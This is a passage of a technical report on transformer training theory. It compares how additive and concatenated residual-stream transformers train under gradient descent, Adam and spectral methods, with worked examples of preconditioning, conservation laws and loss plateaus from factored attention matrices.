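Entry (i, j) of Gᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k links connects i and j. If every attention matrix A is the identity and the stream contains Gᵐ, the next layer computes GᵐGᵐGᵐ = G³ᵐ. The reach therefore triples with each layer, from 1 link to 3 to 9, which explains the limit of 3ᴸ links. Models with non-negative weights provably can't exceed this limit on graphs with at least (7/3)3ᴸ + 2 nodes, which is 23 for two layers. Any such model either connects nodes that should be separate or misses some pair 3ᴸ + 1 links apart.

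To study training, Ye and colleagues use the fact that the names of the nodes don't matter. They prove that if every layer treats relabelled graphs alike and has non-negative weights, each n × n block of its attention matrix must have the form aI + bJ, where J is the matrix of all ones. With 8 nodes, the first attention matrix has 256 entries but only 8 free numbers. Write d_i for the number of ones in row i of G, which is the node's degree plus one. Multiplying out the first layer gives nodes i and j the score

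[a₁₁I + (a₁₂ + a₂₁)G + a₂₂G²]_ij + b₁₁ + b₁₂d_j + b₂₁d_i + b₂₂d_id_j.

The terms with a make up the algorithmic channel, which follows paths through the graph. The terms with b make up the heuristic channel, which uses only the number of links at each node. In many random graphs, well-linked nodes are usually connected, so the heuristic often works. But in a graph made of two separate groups of ten fully linked nodes, every d is 10, and the heuristic channel gives all pairs the same score.

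Which channel dominates depends on the loss. The model treats 1 − e^(−cz) as the probability that a pair with score z is connected, where c is a positive constant. Gradient descent pushes an unconnected pair's score down with constant strength c and a connected pair's score up with strength c/(e^(cz) − 1), which falls from 0.58c when cz is 1 to 0.05c when cz is 3. Early in training, both channels can grow because they raise the scores of connected pairs. Later, those scores are high and the upward push is weaker, but every false connection is still pushed down with strength c. Only the heuristic channel makes false connections between separate parts of a graph, so the downward push shrinks that channel.

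Connected pairs more than 3ᴸ links apart have the opposite effect. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero, so only the heuristic channel can raise it. This loss is infinite when a connected pair has a score of zero, so the heuristic channel can disappear completely only if training includes no connected pairs this far apart. A few may still leave it small enough to be harmless.

The formal results concern projected gradient descent with weight decay, which resets any negative weight to zero after each step and penalizes large weights. Ye and colleagues prove that its limit points satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a constrained minimum normally satisfies. They also show that if the penalty from disconnected graphs is larger than the reward from connected ones, every heuristic weight must be zero at a point that satisfies these conditions. This guarantee is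 weaker than the one for the hidden-graph task, because a KKT point need not have the lowest loss, and the comparison of penalty and reward involves gradients whose size depends on the weights as well as the data.

The experiments did not impose non-negative weights or the symmetric form, and their results support the overall account. A one-layer model trained from random weights on 8-node graphs approached the form aI + bJ. The heuristic share of the weights rose for about 200 of the 10,000 training steps and then declined. When training included only graphs within the model's capacity, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%.

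Separate coordinates matter because each block of the stream holds a single matrix, such as I or G. Relabelling the nodes reorders the coordinates within each block, and the fixed output matrix adds the blocks. An additive transformer with a random projection of G mixes these coordinates, so its weights don't split neatly into a and b.

The symmetry argument depends less on merged attention. If Q and K both started in the symmetric form, gradients averaged over random graphs would keep them in it, although the rest of the proof would need changes. Replacing ReLU with softmax would be a bigger problem, because softmax gives every pair some positive attention, so with non-negative weights this model would label every pair as connected. The conflict between long paths and false connections doesn't depend on these details, and restricting the training graphs also helped standard transformers.

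### Several heads and training plateaus

The theorem for hidden graphs covers one parent per position and one head per layer. With several parents, each first-layer head should learn to attend to a different one. But heads that start with identical weights and have identical roles get identical gradients, so they stay identical. Nichani and colleagues started from small random weights in their experiments with several parents, and left the proof for that case to future work.

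*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on Markov chains in which the next token depends on several earlier ones. As Varre and colleagues describe it, the model has a feed-forward layer that selects the relevant tokens, and training has three stages. The heads attend to different tokens from the start, which avoids the problem of identical heads but removes the period in which heads would have to specialize. Concatenation neither causes nor solves this problem, since additive transformers with identical heads have it too.

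Varre and colleagues explain why training pauses before heads specialize. A k-gram estimator finds earlier occurrences of the last k − 1 tokens and counts which tokens followed them. An induction head does this for k = 2. They prove that when the data require an n-gram estimator, weights that implement a k-gram estimator with k < n are near-stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero.

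The proof writes the gradient as an average of the prediction error times the derivative of the log-prediction. At the k-gram weights, this derivative depends almost entirely on the last k − 1 tokens. The predictions are correct on average given those tokens, so the errors cancel. The bound on the gradient has one term proportional to √c times the squared estimation error and another proportional to T√c e^(−c), where c is the scale of the attention weights. Both terms go to zero as T grows if c grows in proportion to T, even if the squared error falls only as 1/T, the usual rate for sample averages.

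Unused heads don't disturb this balance because the construction sets both the head's value matrix and the part of the second layer that would process its output to zero. The gradient of each contains the other as a factor, so both gradients are zero. A model without value matrices can't switch off a head this way, because its heads always append some average of tokens. The plateau therefore depends on how the weights are divided into matrices, and an additive transformer with value matrices could have the same kind of plateau.

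Varre and colleagues state that addition can replace concatenation in their construction. In a wide enough stream this preserves the function, but the point may no longer be nearly stationary, because an additive transformer may train weights that the simplified model holds fixed, and their gradient could be large. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches these points or how it leaves them. In an experiment with sequences that needed two earlier tokens, both heads first attended uniformly and then to the previous token. One of them later moved to the token before that.

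D'Angelo and Flammarion study a task in which each token depends on one randomly chosen earlier token, and each sequence has its own probabilities for how far back to look. Their three-layer construction itself performs one step of mirror descent, a gradient-based method, to estimate these probabilities from the sequence. The first layer computes how likely each distance is to explain each token. For example, if the transition probabilities are 0.8 from the previous token and 0.2 from the one before, the distances get shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The second layer averages these shares over the sequence, and the third applies a softmax to get the final weights.

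The network performs mirror descent internally while its weights are fixed, so this theorem doesn't describe how the network learns. D'Angelo and Flammarion support learnability with experiments that use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Their construction stores one share for each distance in separate coordinates, which a wide enough additive stream could also do.

### Results and assumptions

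| Work | What it establishes | Restrictions on the model | Start and training | Role of the appended stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Training recovers the hidden graph and brings the loss near its minimum | Two layers, one head each; merged attention; most blocks zero; fixed output | A⁽¹⁾ = 0, A⁽²⁾ = β₀I; one matrix at a time, with unlimited data | Separates positions, tokens and copied tokens |
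| Ye and colleagues | Heuristic weights are zero at KKT points if penalties outweigh rewards | ReLU attention; merged, non-negative, symmetric weights; fixed output | Symmetric start; projected gradient descent with weight decay | Keeps each matrix in its own block, so that the weights split into two channels |
| Chen and colleagues | Training results for Markov chains with longer memory | A feed-forward layer selects tokens | Heads start on different tokens; three stages | Simplifies the analysis |
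| Varre and colleagues | Simpler estimators are near-stationary points | Position-only first layer; trained first-layer values; separate Q and K in the second layer | None, since the theorem concerns points and not paths | Gives each head's copied token its own block |
| D'Angelo and Flammarion | Three layers can carry out one mirror-descent step | Merged attention; learned vectors for relative position | No training theorem; experiments with Adam | Stores the share for each distance separately |

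## How does one gradient step act in each model?

The theorem's formula for turning additive weights into concatenated ones also determines how a gradient step in the additive transformer changes the matching concatenated weights, so we can compare the two models' steps. The general calculation is standard for reparameterized models, where training adjusts one set of numbers but the function depends on another set computed from them. We worked out its application to these two transformers for this report, along with the small examples below that have no named source.

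### Following the gradient through the formula

Let θ be all the additive weights (E, P, W_O and every head's Q, K and V), and let φ(θ) be the matching concatenated weights (W̃_O and every head's Ã). If L is the loss as a function of the concatenated weights, the additive transformer's loss is L(φ(θ)), because the two models compute the same function at matching weights.

Let Dφ be the table of partial derivatives of φ, with one row for each concatenated weight and one column for each additive weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the additive loss is Dφᵀ∇L. Gradient flow therefore changes θ at the rate −Dφᵀ∇L, and the matching concatenated weights change at the rate

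dφ(θ)/dt = −DφDφᵀ∇L.

If we train the concatenated transformer directly, its weights change at the rate −∇L. The additive transformer thus follows the concatenated dynamics preconditioned by DφDφᵀ. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) both start from this equation for a general φ.

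The diagonal entries of DφDφᵀ measure how sensitive each concatenated weight is to the additive weights. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two concatenated weights depend on the same additive weights. When the concatenated transformer is trained directly, the identity matrix replaces DφDφᵀ, so each weight responds only to its own entry of the gradient.

The additive loss changes at the rate −‖Dφᵀ∇L‖², which is never positive, so both models reduce the same loss whenever they move. But the additive transformer can stop where the concatenated one would keep reducing it, because Dφᵀ∇L can be zero when ∇L is not, as when a head's query and key matrices both start at zero.

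A narrow stream restricts the additive model's steps further. In the two-layer example with a stream of width 30, DφDφᵀ has 5,700 rows, but its rank is at most 3,900, the number of degrees of freedom left in the additive weights. A concatenated gradient step could therefore move in at least 1,800 independent directions that a small additive step can't. Moving in some of these directions may leave the function unchanged, so this count doesn't measure how different the two functions become.

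### One function, two speeds

The preconditioner can depend on more than the function the model currently computes. Suppose that a concatenated transformer has a single weight w, and that the additive one replaces it with a product ab, as in a head with a one-dimensional query and key. Then

dw/dt = −(a² + b²) L′(w).

The settings (a, b) = (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.01) both give w = 0.01. The table shows one step of gradient descent from each, with the loss ½(w − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1.

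| Trained weights | Starting w | Speed factor | w after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w itself | 0.01 | 1 | 0.109 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| a = 1, b = 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.109 |

The two products start as the same function but differ after one gradient step. A concatenated gradient step that depends only on w therefore cannot match both.

In this small case, w and the starting weights together do determine the speed. Gradient flow changes a² and b² at the same rate, −2wL′(w), so a² − b² stays constant. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) calls a quantity a conservation law if gradient flow keeps it constant for every dataset and every starting point. Writing a₀ and b₀ for the starting values, Marcotte and colleagues use this law to replace the speed factor with

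√((a₀² − b₀²)² + 4w²).

When w reaches 1, the speed factors are 2 and about 2.24, so the difference between them has shrunk from fiftyfold to 12 percent. The slow start greatly affects learning times, as discussed in the next section.

The additive transformer has conservation laws of this kind too. For each head, QᵀQ − KᵀK stays constant. Across the whole model, the sum of the squared entries of E and P, minus the same sum for W_O and every Q and K, also stays constant, because doubling E and P while halving W_O and every Q and K leaves the function unchanged. The initial scale of the embeddings relative to these other matrices therefore constrains the model throughout training.

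### One weight in several places

Preconditioning can change the direction of a step as well as its speed. Suppose that an additive weight a contributes to two concatenated weights, u = ab and v = ac. The preconditioner for u and v is

[a² + b², bc; bc, a² + c²],

which is [5, 6; 6, 10] when a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. Now suppose that raising u would lower the training loss and that v has no effect on it. A concatenated gradient step raises u and leaves v alone. An additive step raises u by 5 units and v by 6, because it increases a, and v depends on a too.

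If v affects only inputs that are missing from the training data, the two models will now give different outputs for those inputs. In a two-layer transformer, the first value matrix V₁ and the embeddings both play the role of a. Embedding vectors that are not orthogonal add further off-diagonal terms, which depend on the Gram matrix of the features.

### When the steps agree

If DφDφᵀ = cI along the whole path for some positive constant c, the two models follow the same path, but the additive model moves c times as fast. Dividing the additive model's learning rate by c makes them agree at every moment. If c instead varies during training, the models still pass through the same functions in the same order, but no fixed learning rate keeps them matched in time.

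This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Different concatenated weights can compute the same function, so the preconditioner can act arbitrarily in directions that leave the function unchanged. Exact agreement requires only that −DφDφᵀ∇L and −c∇L change the function in the same way.

The wide additive copy described earlier satisfies the strict condition with c = 1 when its embeddings, keys and values are frozen. This holds even if we train all of Q along with W_O, not only the corner of Q that holds A. (The published formulas for K and V use the width after each layer, but they should use the width before it.)

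Before a given layer, only the coordinates that earlier steps have filled are nonzero, so the rows of Q that would read the empty coordinates get no gradient. The key matrix passes on the same filled coordinates and no others, so the remaining columns of Q get no gradient either. This leaves

∂L/∂Q = [∂L/∂A, 0; 0, 0] and ∂L/∂W_O = ∂L/∂W̃_O.

The zeros in Q stay zero without being frozen. In the two-layer example, the two query matrices have 28,800 entries, of which only 4,500 can change. Adding the 1,200 entries of W_O gives 5,700 active weights, as many as in the concatenated transformer. The calculation does not depend on small steps, so the agreement holds at any shared learning rate.

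### What changes when every weight trains

Training the keys as well already breaks the agreement. Write G for ∂L/∂A. In the copy, K starts as an identity matrix on the relevant corner, so the initial rate of change is

dA/dt = −(I + AAᵀ)G.

Training Q contributes −G and training K contributes −AAᵀG. The size of K's contribution depends on A's singular values, which measure how strongly A stretches vectors in each of its principal directions. In a direction with singular value 3, the two contributions add up to 1 + 3² = 10 times the contribution from Q alone. Where the singular value is zero, the factor is 1 because K contributes nothing.

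A different starting scale can make the extra term small. If K starts at 10I and Q at A/10, and the learning rate is divided by 100, the factor for the same direction is initially 1.0009. Almost all of the step comes from the term scaled by the large key matrix, which itself barely changes relative to its size. Large frozen keys are therefore a limiting case of very unbalanced training.

Training the embeddings and values also breaks down the separation between the copy's coordinates. With one layer and one head, W_O splits into W₁, which acts on the token's original coordinates, and W₂, which acts on the head's output. Let H₁ and H₂ be the gradients of the loss with respect to W₁ and W₂. The embeddings start at zero in the coordinates reserved for the head's output, but their gradient there is W₂ᵀH₁, so these coordinates are generally nonzero after one step. Similarly, the gradient of the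 value matrix has a block W₁ᵀH₂, which makes the head write to the token's original coordinates.

The two models need not separate at the first step. In their experiments with one parent per position, Nichani and colleagues initialized the attention and output matrices to zero. If we copy that initialization into the wide additive transformer, the first update is the same in both models even when every weight trains, because W_O is zero and blocks the gradient to everything before it. The first update makes W_O nonzero, so the second generally separates the models.

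Weight decay affects the two models differently even where their gradients agree. It shrinks each trained weight by a fixed proportion at every step, so a product of several matrices shrinks faster than a single matrix. Each entry of a concatenated attention matrix decays at the set rate λ. In the additive transformer, the first-layer block EᵀQKᵀE has four factors and decays at 4λ, while the second-layer block EᵀQ₂K₂ᵀV₁E has five and decays at 5λ. A single decay setting for the concatenated transformer can't reproduce both rates.

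### Lessons from simpler models

Linear networks are a clean test of whether equal expressivity implies equal training dynamics. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) compares a single matrix W with a product of several matrices. If the intermediate layers are wide enough, both can represent all linear functions and no others, so any difference in training must come from the parameterization.

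For a product W₂W₁, their theorem assumes a balanced start, W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, which holds approximately when all weights start near zero. The product W = W₂W₁ then follows

dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^(1/2)∇L − ∇L(WᵀW)^(1/2).

If W is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1, this rule multiplies their gradients by 0.02 and 2, and the gradients of the off-diagonal entries by 1.01. Strong directions therefore learn faster, and weak ones slower, than if W were trained directly. This can speed up or slow down training overall. Arora and colleagues report faster training on some regression problems whose loss raises errors to a power above 2, while earlier work on squared errors found that depth slowed training slightly. Arora and colleagues also prove that adding a fixed penalty to the loss of the single matrix can't reproduce the acceleration, so for linear models at least, choosing a suitable regularizer can't remove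 the difference between the parameterizations.

In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) apply the same theorem to one-layer softmax attention. They derive the preconditioner for the product of the output and value matrices, and an analogous one for queries and keys. They then train four versions of the model, with each product either factored or merged. Each sequence in the task belongs to one of four classes and contains some tokens that identify its class and others that are common to all classes.

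All four versions reached a training loss of about 0.001 or less under stochastic gradient descent. When both products were factored, the model made many correct predictions with little attention on the informative tokens. It attended to those tokens more strongly with a merged output-value matrix. The loss alone would not have revealed this difference. The models had one layer and no appended stream, so the experiment isolates the effect of factoring.

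A preconditioner is easier to analyse if it is part of a mirror flow, the continuous version of mirror descent. Mirror flow has the form

dw/dt = −(∇²R(w))⁻¹∇L(w),

where R is a convex function that determines how each direction is scaled. For example, if each weight is a square, w_i = x_i², ordinary gradient flow on x makes w follow a mirror flow in which each w_i moves at a speed proportional to itself. Knowing R can reveal which solution training prefers, a subject for a later section.

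Li and colleagues prove that, for commuting parameterizations, gradient flow on the underlying weights is a mirror flow for w, under some regularity conditions, with an R that depends on the starting point but not on the loss. A parameterization commutes if following the gradient of one entry of w for a while, and then that of another, always leads to the same place as following them in the opposite order.

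The single product ab commutes trivially because it has only one entry, but the pair ab and ac doesn't commute. Following the gradient of ab changes a and b, which alters the gradient of ac, so following the two gradients in the opposite order leads to a different point. Li and colleagues show that matrix factorizations such as QKᵀ also fail to commute in general, so their theorem doesn't cover attention with separate queries and keys. The map from additive to concatenated weights contains both these factorizations and shared matrices.

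Marcotte and colleagues require only that the current product and the starting weights together determine the preconditioner. For factored attention with a fixed stream and full-rank matrices, this holds if QᵀQ − KᵀK starts as a multiple of the identity. Otherwise, they prove that no such rule, even a piecewise smooth one, can hold for every loss. Two runs from the same Q and K can then reach the same attention matrix by different routes and take different next steps from it. Independent random values for Q and K almost never meet the condition when a head has more than one dimension. The next step in a typical additive transformer therefore depends on the history of training as well as on the current function and the starting point.

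### The choice of optimizer

The analysis above assumes plain gradient descent. Other optimizers transform the gradient before using it, so the comparison between the two models changes with the optimizer. For the earlier example w = ab, the table gives the change in w at a small first step, relative to training w itself with the same optimizer.

| Method | w itself | a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | a = 1, b = 0.01 |
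|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.02 | 1.0001 |
| Natural gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adam | 1 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| Spectral descent | 1 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

Natural gradient flow measures the size of a step by how much the predictions change. It multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. By the chain rule, the additive model's Fisher matrix is DφᵀF̃Dφ, where F̃ is the concatenated model's. If small steps in the additive model can change the function in every way that small steps in the concatenated model can, the factors of Dφ cancel, and both functions change at the same rate.

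A narrow stream can violate this condition because it cannot make some changes to the function. Finite step sizes and the approximations to F that large models require also reintroduce some dependence on the parameterization. The weights also retain information about their initialization. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) shows that natural gradient flow locally preserves the conservation laws that ordinary gradient flow obeys for φ. In the example, a² − b² stays constant as before, but it no longer affects how fast w changes.

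Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost the same amount, so w = ab changes in proportion to a + b. The speed at which w changes now differs between the two starting points by a factor of 5 instead of 50.

Adam also depends on the coordinate system. If we rotate the coordinates of an additive stream and adjust all the matrices to match, gradient descent still produces the same function at every step, but Adam generally doesn't. For example, if two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1, Adam's first step changes both equally, along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, take Adam's first step and rotate back, the step is along (1, 0). The one-hot coordinates of a concatenated transformer separate tokens, positions and copied features, while a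 random additive stream mixes them. Adam can therefore train the two models differently even when gradient descent would not.

Spectral methods update each weight matrix as a whole. If a gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where S contains its singular values, spectral descent moves the weights along −UVᵀ, a step of equal size in every direction with a nonzero singular value. Muon approximates this step and adds momentum, and developers have used it to train models such as DeepSeek-V4, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026). Rotating the stream doesn't affect exact spectral descent, because U and V rotate with the gradient, but rescaling does, as the table shows for single-entry matrices.

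Factoring also matters under spectral descent, but in a different way. Dragutinović and colleagues describe two-layer linear networks in which spectral descent learns a component of strength s in time proportional to √s. When spectral descent trains a single matrix from zero with squared error, every component grows at the same constant speed, so the time is proportional to s. A component of strength 4 therefore takes twice as long to learn as one of strength 1 in the factored model, and four times as long in the single matrix.

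In multi-head attention without softmax, gradient descent learns the heads one after another, while spectral descent learns them all at once. In an experiment with a two-layer softmax transformer, the version trained with stochastic gradient descent generalized to related data it had not seen, but the version trained with Muon did not. Changing the optimizer can thus alter both the order of learning and the final solution, even with the same architecture.

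Using different learning rates for different matrices acts as another preconditioner. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised the learning rate for queries and keys a hundredfold on a subject-verb agreement task. Test accuracy rose only from 92.4 to 93.4 percent, but the share of examples in which the model put a large part of its attention on the relevant words rose from 42 to 77 percent.

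Experiments on concatenated transformers need careful interpretation when their optimizer differs from the one in the theorems. Nichani and colleagues used gradient descent for tasks with one parent per position, as in their proof, but Adam for tasks with several parents. The frozen copy would match the concatenated transformer in both cases, because Adam also leaves a weight at zero if its gradient is always zero. An ordinary additive transformer has a different preconditioner in each case.

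## What changes when query, key and value matrices are trained separately?

Most theoretical work on concatenated transformers trains one matrix A in place of QKᵀ and leaves out V, with W_O taking over its role. Both choices are independent of whether the model appends or adds. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) merges queries and keys in an additive transformer. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) merges them in a single attention layer and also fixes the value matrix at the identity. A concatenated transformer can also train Q and K separately. We can therefore study the effect of training the matrices separately in models where it makes no difference whether the stream adds or appends, and then ask how much of that effect a concatenated transformer would share. Calculations below without a named source are our own.

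### How a product creates a plateau

Under gradient flow on the loss ½(w − 1)², a single trained weight w moves at the rate 1 − w and reaches 0.5 at time ln(2(1 − w₀)), where w₀ is its starting value. This time is 0.68 for w₀ = 0.01 and 0.69 for w₀ = 0.0001. Starting closer to zero barely changes the time because the gradient is already large there.

If we replace w with a product ab whose factors start equal, the speed factor a² + b² from the previous section is 2w, so w moves at the rate 2w(1 − w) and reaches 0.5 at time ½ ln((1 − w₀)/w₀). When the product starts small, it barely moves at first, so the loss plateaus. With three equal factors, the plateau lasts longer.

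| Trained weights | Rate of change of w | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.0001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 − w | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| a and b, with w = ab | 2w(1 − w) | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| a, b and c, with w = abc | 3w^(4/3)(1 − w) | 3.77 | 20.69 |

A product whose factors both start at zero stays at zero. This point is a saddle because the gradient vanishes there, but the loss falls if both factors move away from zero with the same sign. If training starts from a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, the two factors shrink at the same rate, and w approaches zero from below without ever crossing it.

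An unbalanced start can avoid the plateau. From a = 1 and b = 0.01, the product reaches 0.5 at time 0.59, slightly sooner than the single weight. Once w passes 0.5, the factor 2w exceeds 1, so a balanced product moves faster than a single weight at the same value.

Factoring also exaggerates differences between weights. Suppose training pushes two attention scores upward with constant strengths of 1 and 0.5. If each score is a single weight starting at zero, the second reaches 0.5 when the first reaches 1. If each is a product of two equal weights, and the product starts at 0.0001, the second reaches only 0.01 when the first reaches 1. The ratio between the scores is then 100 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, so they appear to be learned one after the other.

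### The same attention layer with merged and separate weights

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison in attention itself. The task is linear regression from examples. Each sequence contains N pairs (x, y) that follow a random linear rule, new for every sequence, followed by an input x_q whose y the model must predict. The inputs have D coordinates. The model is one layer of linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights without a softmax.

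Let β be the average of y times x over the N pairs. After setting to zero some weights that the task doesn't need, and that then stay at zero, the two versions predict

merged: Σᵢ vᵢ βᵀUᵢx_q

separate: Σᵢ Σᵣ vᵢ βᵀkᵢᵣqᵢᵣᵀx_q

where i runs over the H heads and r over the R dimensions of each head's queries and keys. Uᵢ is the merged matrix, kᵢᵣ and qᵢᵣ are key and query vectors, and vᵢ is a single value weight. If RH is at least D, the two versions can compute the same functions.

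This layer adds its output to the residual stream. But the prediction comes from a coordinate where the input is zero, so appending the output instead would give the same prediction and gradients. Any difference between the versions must come from how the weights are factored.

The scalar calculation is a special case of this model. If x has one coordinate of unit variance and the sequences are very long, a merged head is the product of two weights in the table, v and U, and a separate head is the product of three, v, k and q. Merging queries and keys shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it, since the value weight still multiplies the merged weight.

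The extra coordinates also change the number of stationary points. The merged version has stationary points only where all weights are zero or the loss is minimized. At the stationary points of the separate version, the model computes 2ᴰ different functions, one for each subset of the input's D principal directions (the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix). Each function predicts correctly from the directions in its subset and ignores the rest.

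Partial solutions are stationary only when the query and key are trained separately. Let the matrix E be the remaining error. In the merged version, gradient flow changes Uᵢ at the rate vᵢE. In the separate version, for heads with one query and one key vector, it changes kᵢ at the rate vᵢEqᵢ, qᵢ at the rate vᵢEᵀkᵢ, and vᵢ at the rate kᵢᵀEqᵢ. Suppose one head has learned the first principal direction and the other heads are at zero. E then has no component along that direction. The active head's key and query both point along it, so Eqᵢ and Eᵀkᵢ are zero and no weights change. In the merged version, vᵢE is nonzero as long as vᵢ is, so the same head goes on to learn the other directions.

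Zhang and colleagues trained the version with separate matrices on four input coordinates and 31 examples per sequence, using four heads, each with one query and one key vector. The variances along the four principal directions were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula gives plateaus at losses of 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. In six runs with different random initial weights, the loss paused at the predicted values and fell abruptly between them. Each time it fell, the key and query of one more head grew and aligned with the next direction. The time needed to learn a direction from small weights is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the fourth direction takes about 16 times as long as the first.

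The merged version has one plateau and one abrupt fall. Its waiting time is proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the initial weight size, as for the product of two factors in the table. Both versions end at the same solution, which is close to ordinary least-squares regression on the examples in the sequence. But if training stops on one of the plateaus, the separate version performs principal component regression, which uses only the directions learned so far.

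The theory covers only linear attention, but Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with softmax attention. The loss again fell abruptly once in the merged version and several times in the separate version, with slower training between the falls.

### Head size, initial weights and a contrary result

In practice, heads have more than one query and key dimension, which removes some of the plateaus. With eight input coordinates, heads of rank one gave plateaus at all eight predicted values. Heads of rank two gave long plateaus at four of them, and heads of rank four at only two. By the same pattern, a head of rank eight should leave only the initial plateau.

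This happens because all the key and query vectors in a head share one value weight, v. The first pair has to grow together with v, as a product of three small numbers. When later pairs in the same head grow, v is already large. In the scalar model, if v, k and q all start at about 0.046, their product takes a time of 20.7 to reach 0.5. If v is already at 1, it takes only 3.1. Much of the difference between the merged and separate loss curves therefore comes from splitting attention into small heads, each with its own value weight, as well as from separating Q and K.

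Staged learning also requires small initial weights. When Zhang and colleagues made the initial weights larger, all the plateaus became shorter in both versions. At the largest scale they tried, both loss curves fell smoothly and exponentially. They note that initial weights in practice often lie between these extremes and produce loss curves that combine plateaus with exponential decay.

An older comparison found much less difference between the parameterizations. Li, Bai and Huang (2025), in *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, first released in 2024, used the same kind of regression task with 20 input coordinates and 100 examples per sequence. They fixed the value matrix at the identity and trained QᵀK either as one matrix or as two separate factors. With 120 training sequences, the two versions had similar training curves, but the separate version ended with a lower error on new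 tasks. With 720 sequences, they performed almost equally well, and the separate version converged slightly faster on new tasks. Li, Bai and Huang use these results in an appendix to justify merging the factors, but they write in the main text that separate training changes the learning dynamics while giving the same performance.

These results are compatible with staged learning, because the setup removes most of its causes:

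- With the value matrix fixed, the merged model's prediction is linear in its weights. The loss is then quadratic and has no saddle, and the separate version multiplies two trained matrices instead of three.
- Every input coordinate has the same variance, so no direction has a head start.
- The query and key matrices have full rank, so there are no small heads to learn one at a time.
- The merged weights seem to start from standard normal values, which are far from small.

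The difference on 120 sequences probably comes from implicit bias rather than training speed. The merged matrix has 420 entries that affect the prediction, so many settings of those entries fit 120 sequences perfectly, and training probably leads the two versions to different ones.

### Different attention at the same loss

Merging also affects the value side of a head. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained four combinations of factored and merged products. The fully merged model most resembles a concatenated transformer, which trains A and W_O. The fully factored model, which resembles a standard attention head, attended less to the informative tokens than the models with a merged output-value matrix, although all of them reached a similar loss.

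The explanation starts from the preconditioner for balanced products in the previous section. For the output and value matrices W_O and W_V, balance means W_OᵀW_O = W_VW_Vᵀ. The preconditioner depends on the current weights, and doubling the product W_OW_V doubles the preconditioner.

A factored output-value matrix therefore behaves roughly like a merged one whose learning rate rises as its weights grow. Larger output weights keep lowering cross-entropy loss, so this acceleration can have a large effect late in training.

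To test how this affects attention, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share α of attention given to informative tokens, trained only the output and value weights, and measured how much the loss would fall if α increased by 0.005. With factored weights, the loss was already near zero at α = 0.2, and raising α beyond 0.4 would have reduced it little further. With a merged matrix, the loss fell more slowly for α between 0.2 and 0.8, so sharper attention remained useful for longer. An output-value circuit that learns quickly therefore removes the error that would otherwise have trained the attention scores.

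They also solved a simplified case in which each product is merged into a single matrix and the informative tokens have orthogonal vectors. Training then reduces to two numbers, the output strength μ_OV and the attention strength μ_QK. Until attention saturates, μ_OV grows like ln t and μ_QK grows like r(ln t)², where t is time and r is the query-key learning rate divided by the output-value learning rate.

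Dividing one of their equations by the other and integrating gives a relation that the paper doesn't state:

μ_QK + (m/n)(e^(μ_QK) − 1) = r μ_OV² (M − 1)/(2Mb).

Each sequence has m informative tokens and n common tokens. There are M classes, each with a pool of b informative tokens. The relation determines how sharp attention is when the loss reaches a given value. The table uses the simulation's settings of m = 5, n = 50, M = 5 and b = 50. Attention starts uniform, with 9 percent on the informative tokens.

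| Learning-rate ratio r | Attention on informative tokens when the loss reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 100 | 96% |

This agrees with their simulations, in which the loss approached zero for both r = 0.01 and r = 100, but attention stayed close to uniform in the first case and went almost entirely to informative tokens in the second.

As expected, raising the query-key learning rate shrank the differences between the four trained models. The fully factored and fully merged models both came to resemble the model with factored attention and a merged output-value matrix. At least part of the effect of factoring is therefore a change in relative learning speeds, which suitable learning rates can offset. Vashisht and Ramaswamy caution that the learning-rate ratio is one way to probe the dynamics and may not be the only cause.

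Raising the query-key learning rate also shifts attention toward relevant words in real text, though less strongly in deeper models. In a six-layer model that answers questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset, a 20-fold increase raised the share of examples with most attention on relevant words from 13 to 43 percent. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, rose only from 56.1 to 56.9. In one-layer models that detect hate speech, a 30-fold increase raised the share from 0 to 44 percent. With two layers it rose from 5 to 10 percent, and with four from 9 to 13. All of these models kept separate query and key matrices, so the experiments show the effect of relative learning speed, not of merging the matrices.

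### Why small initial weights delay attention

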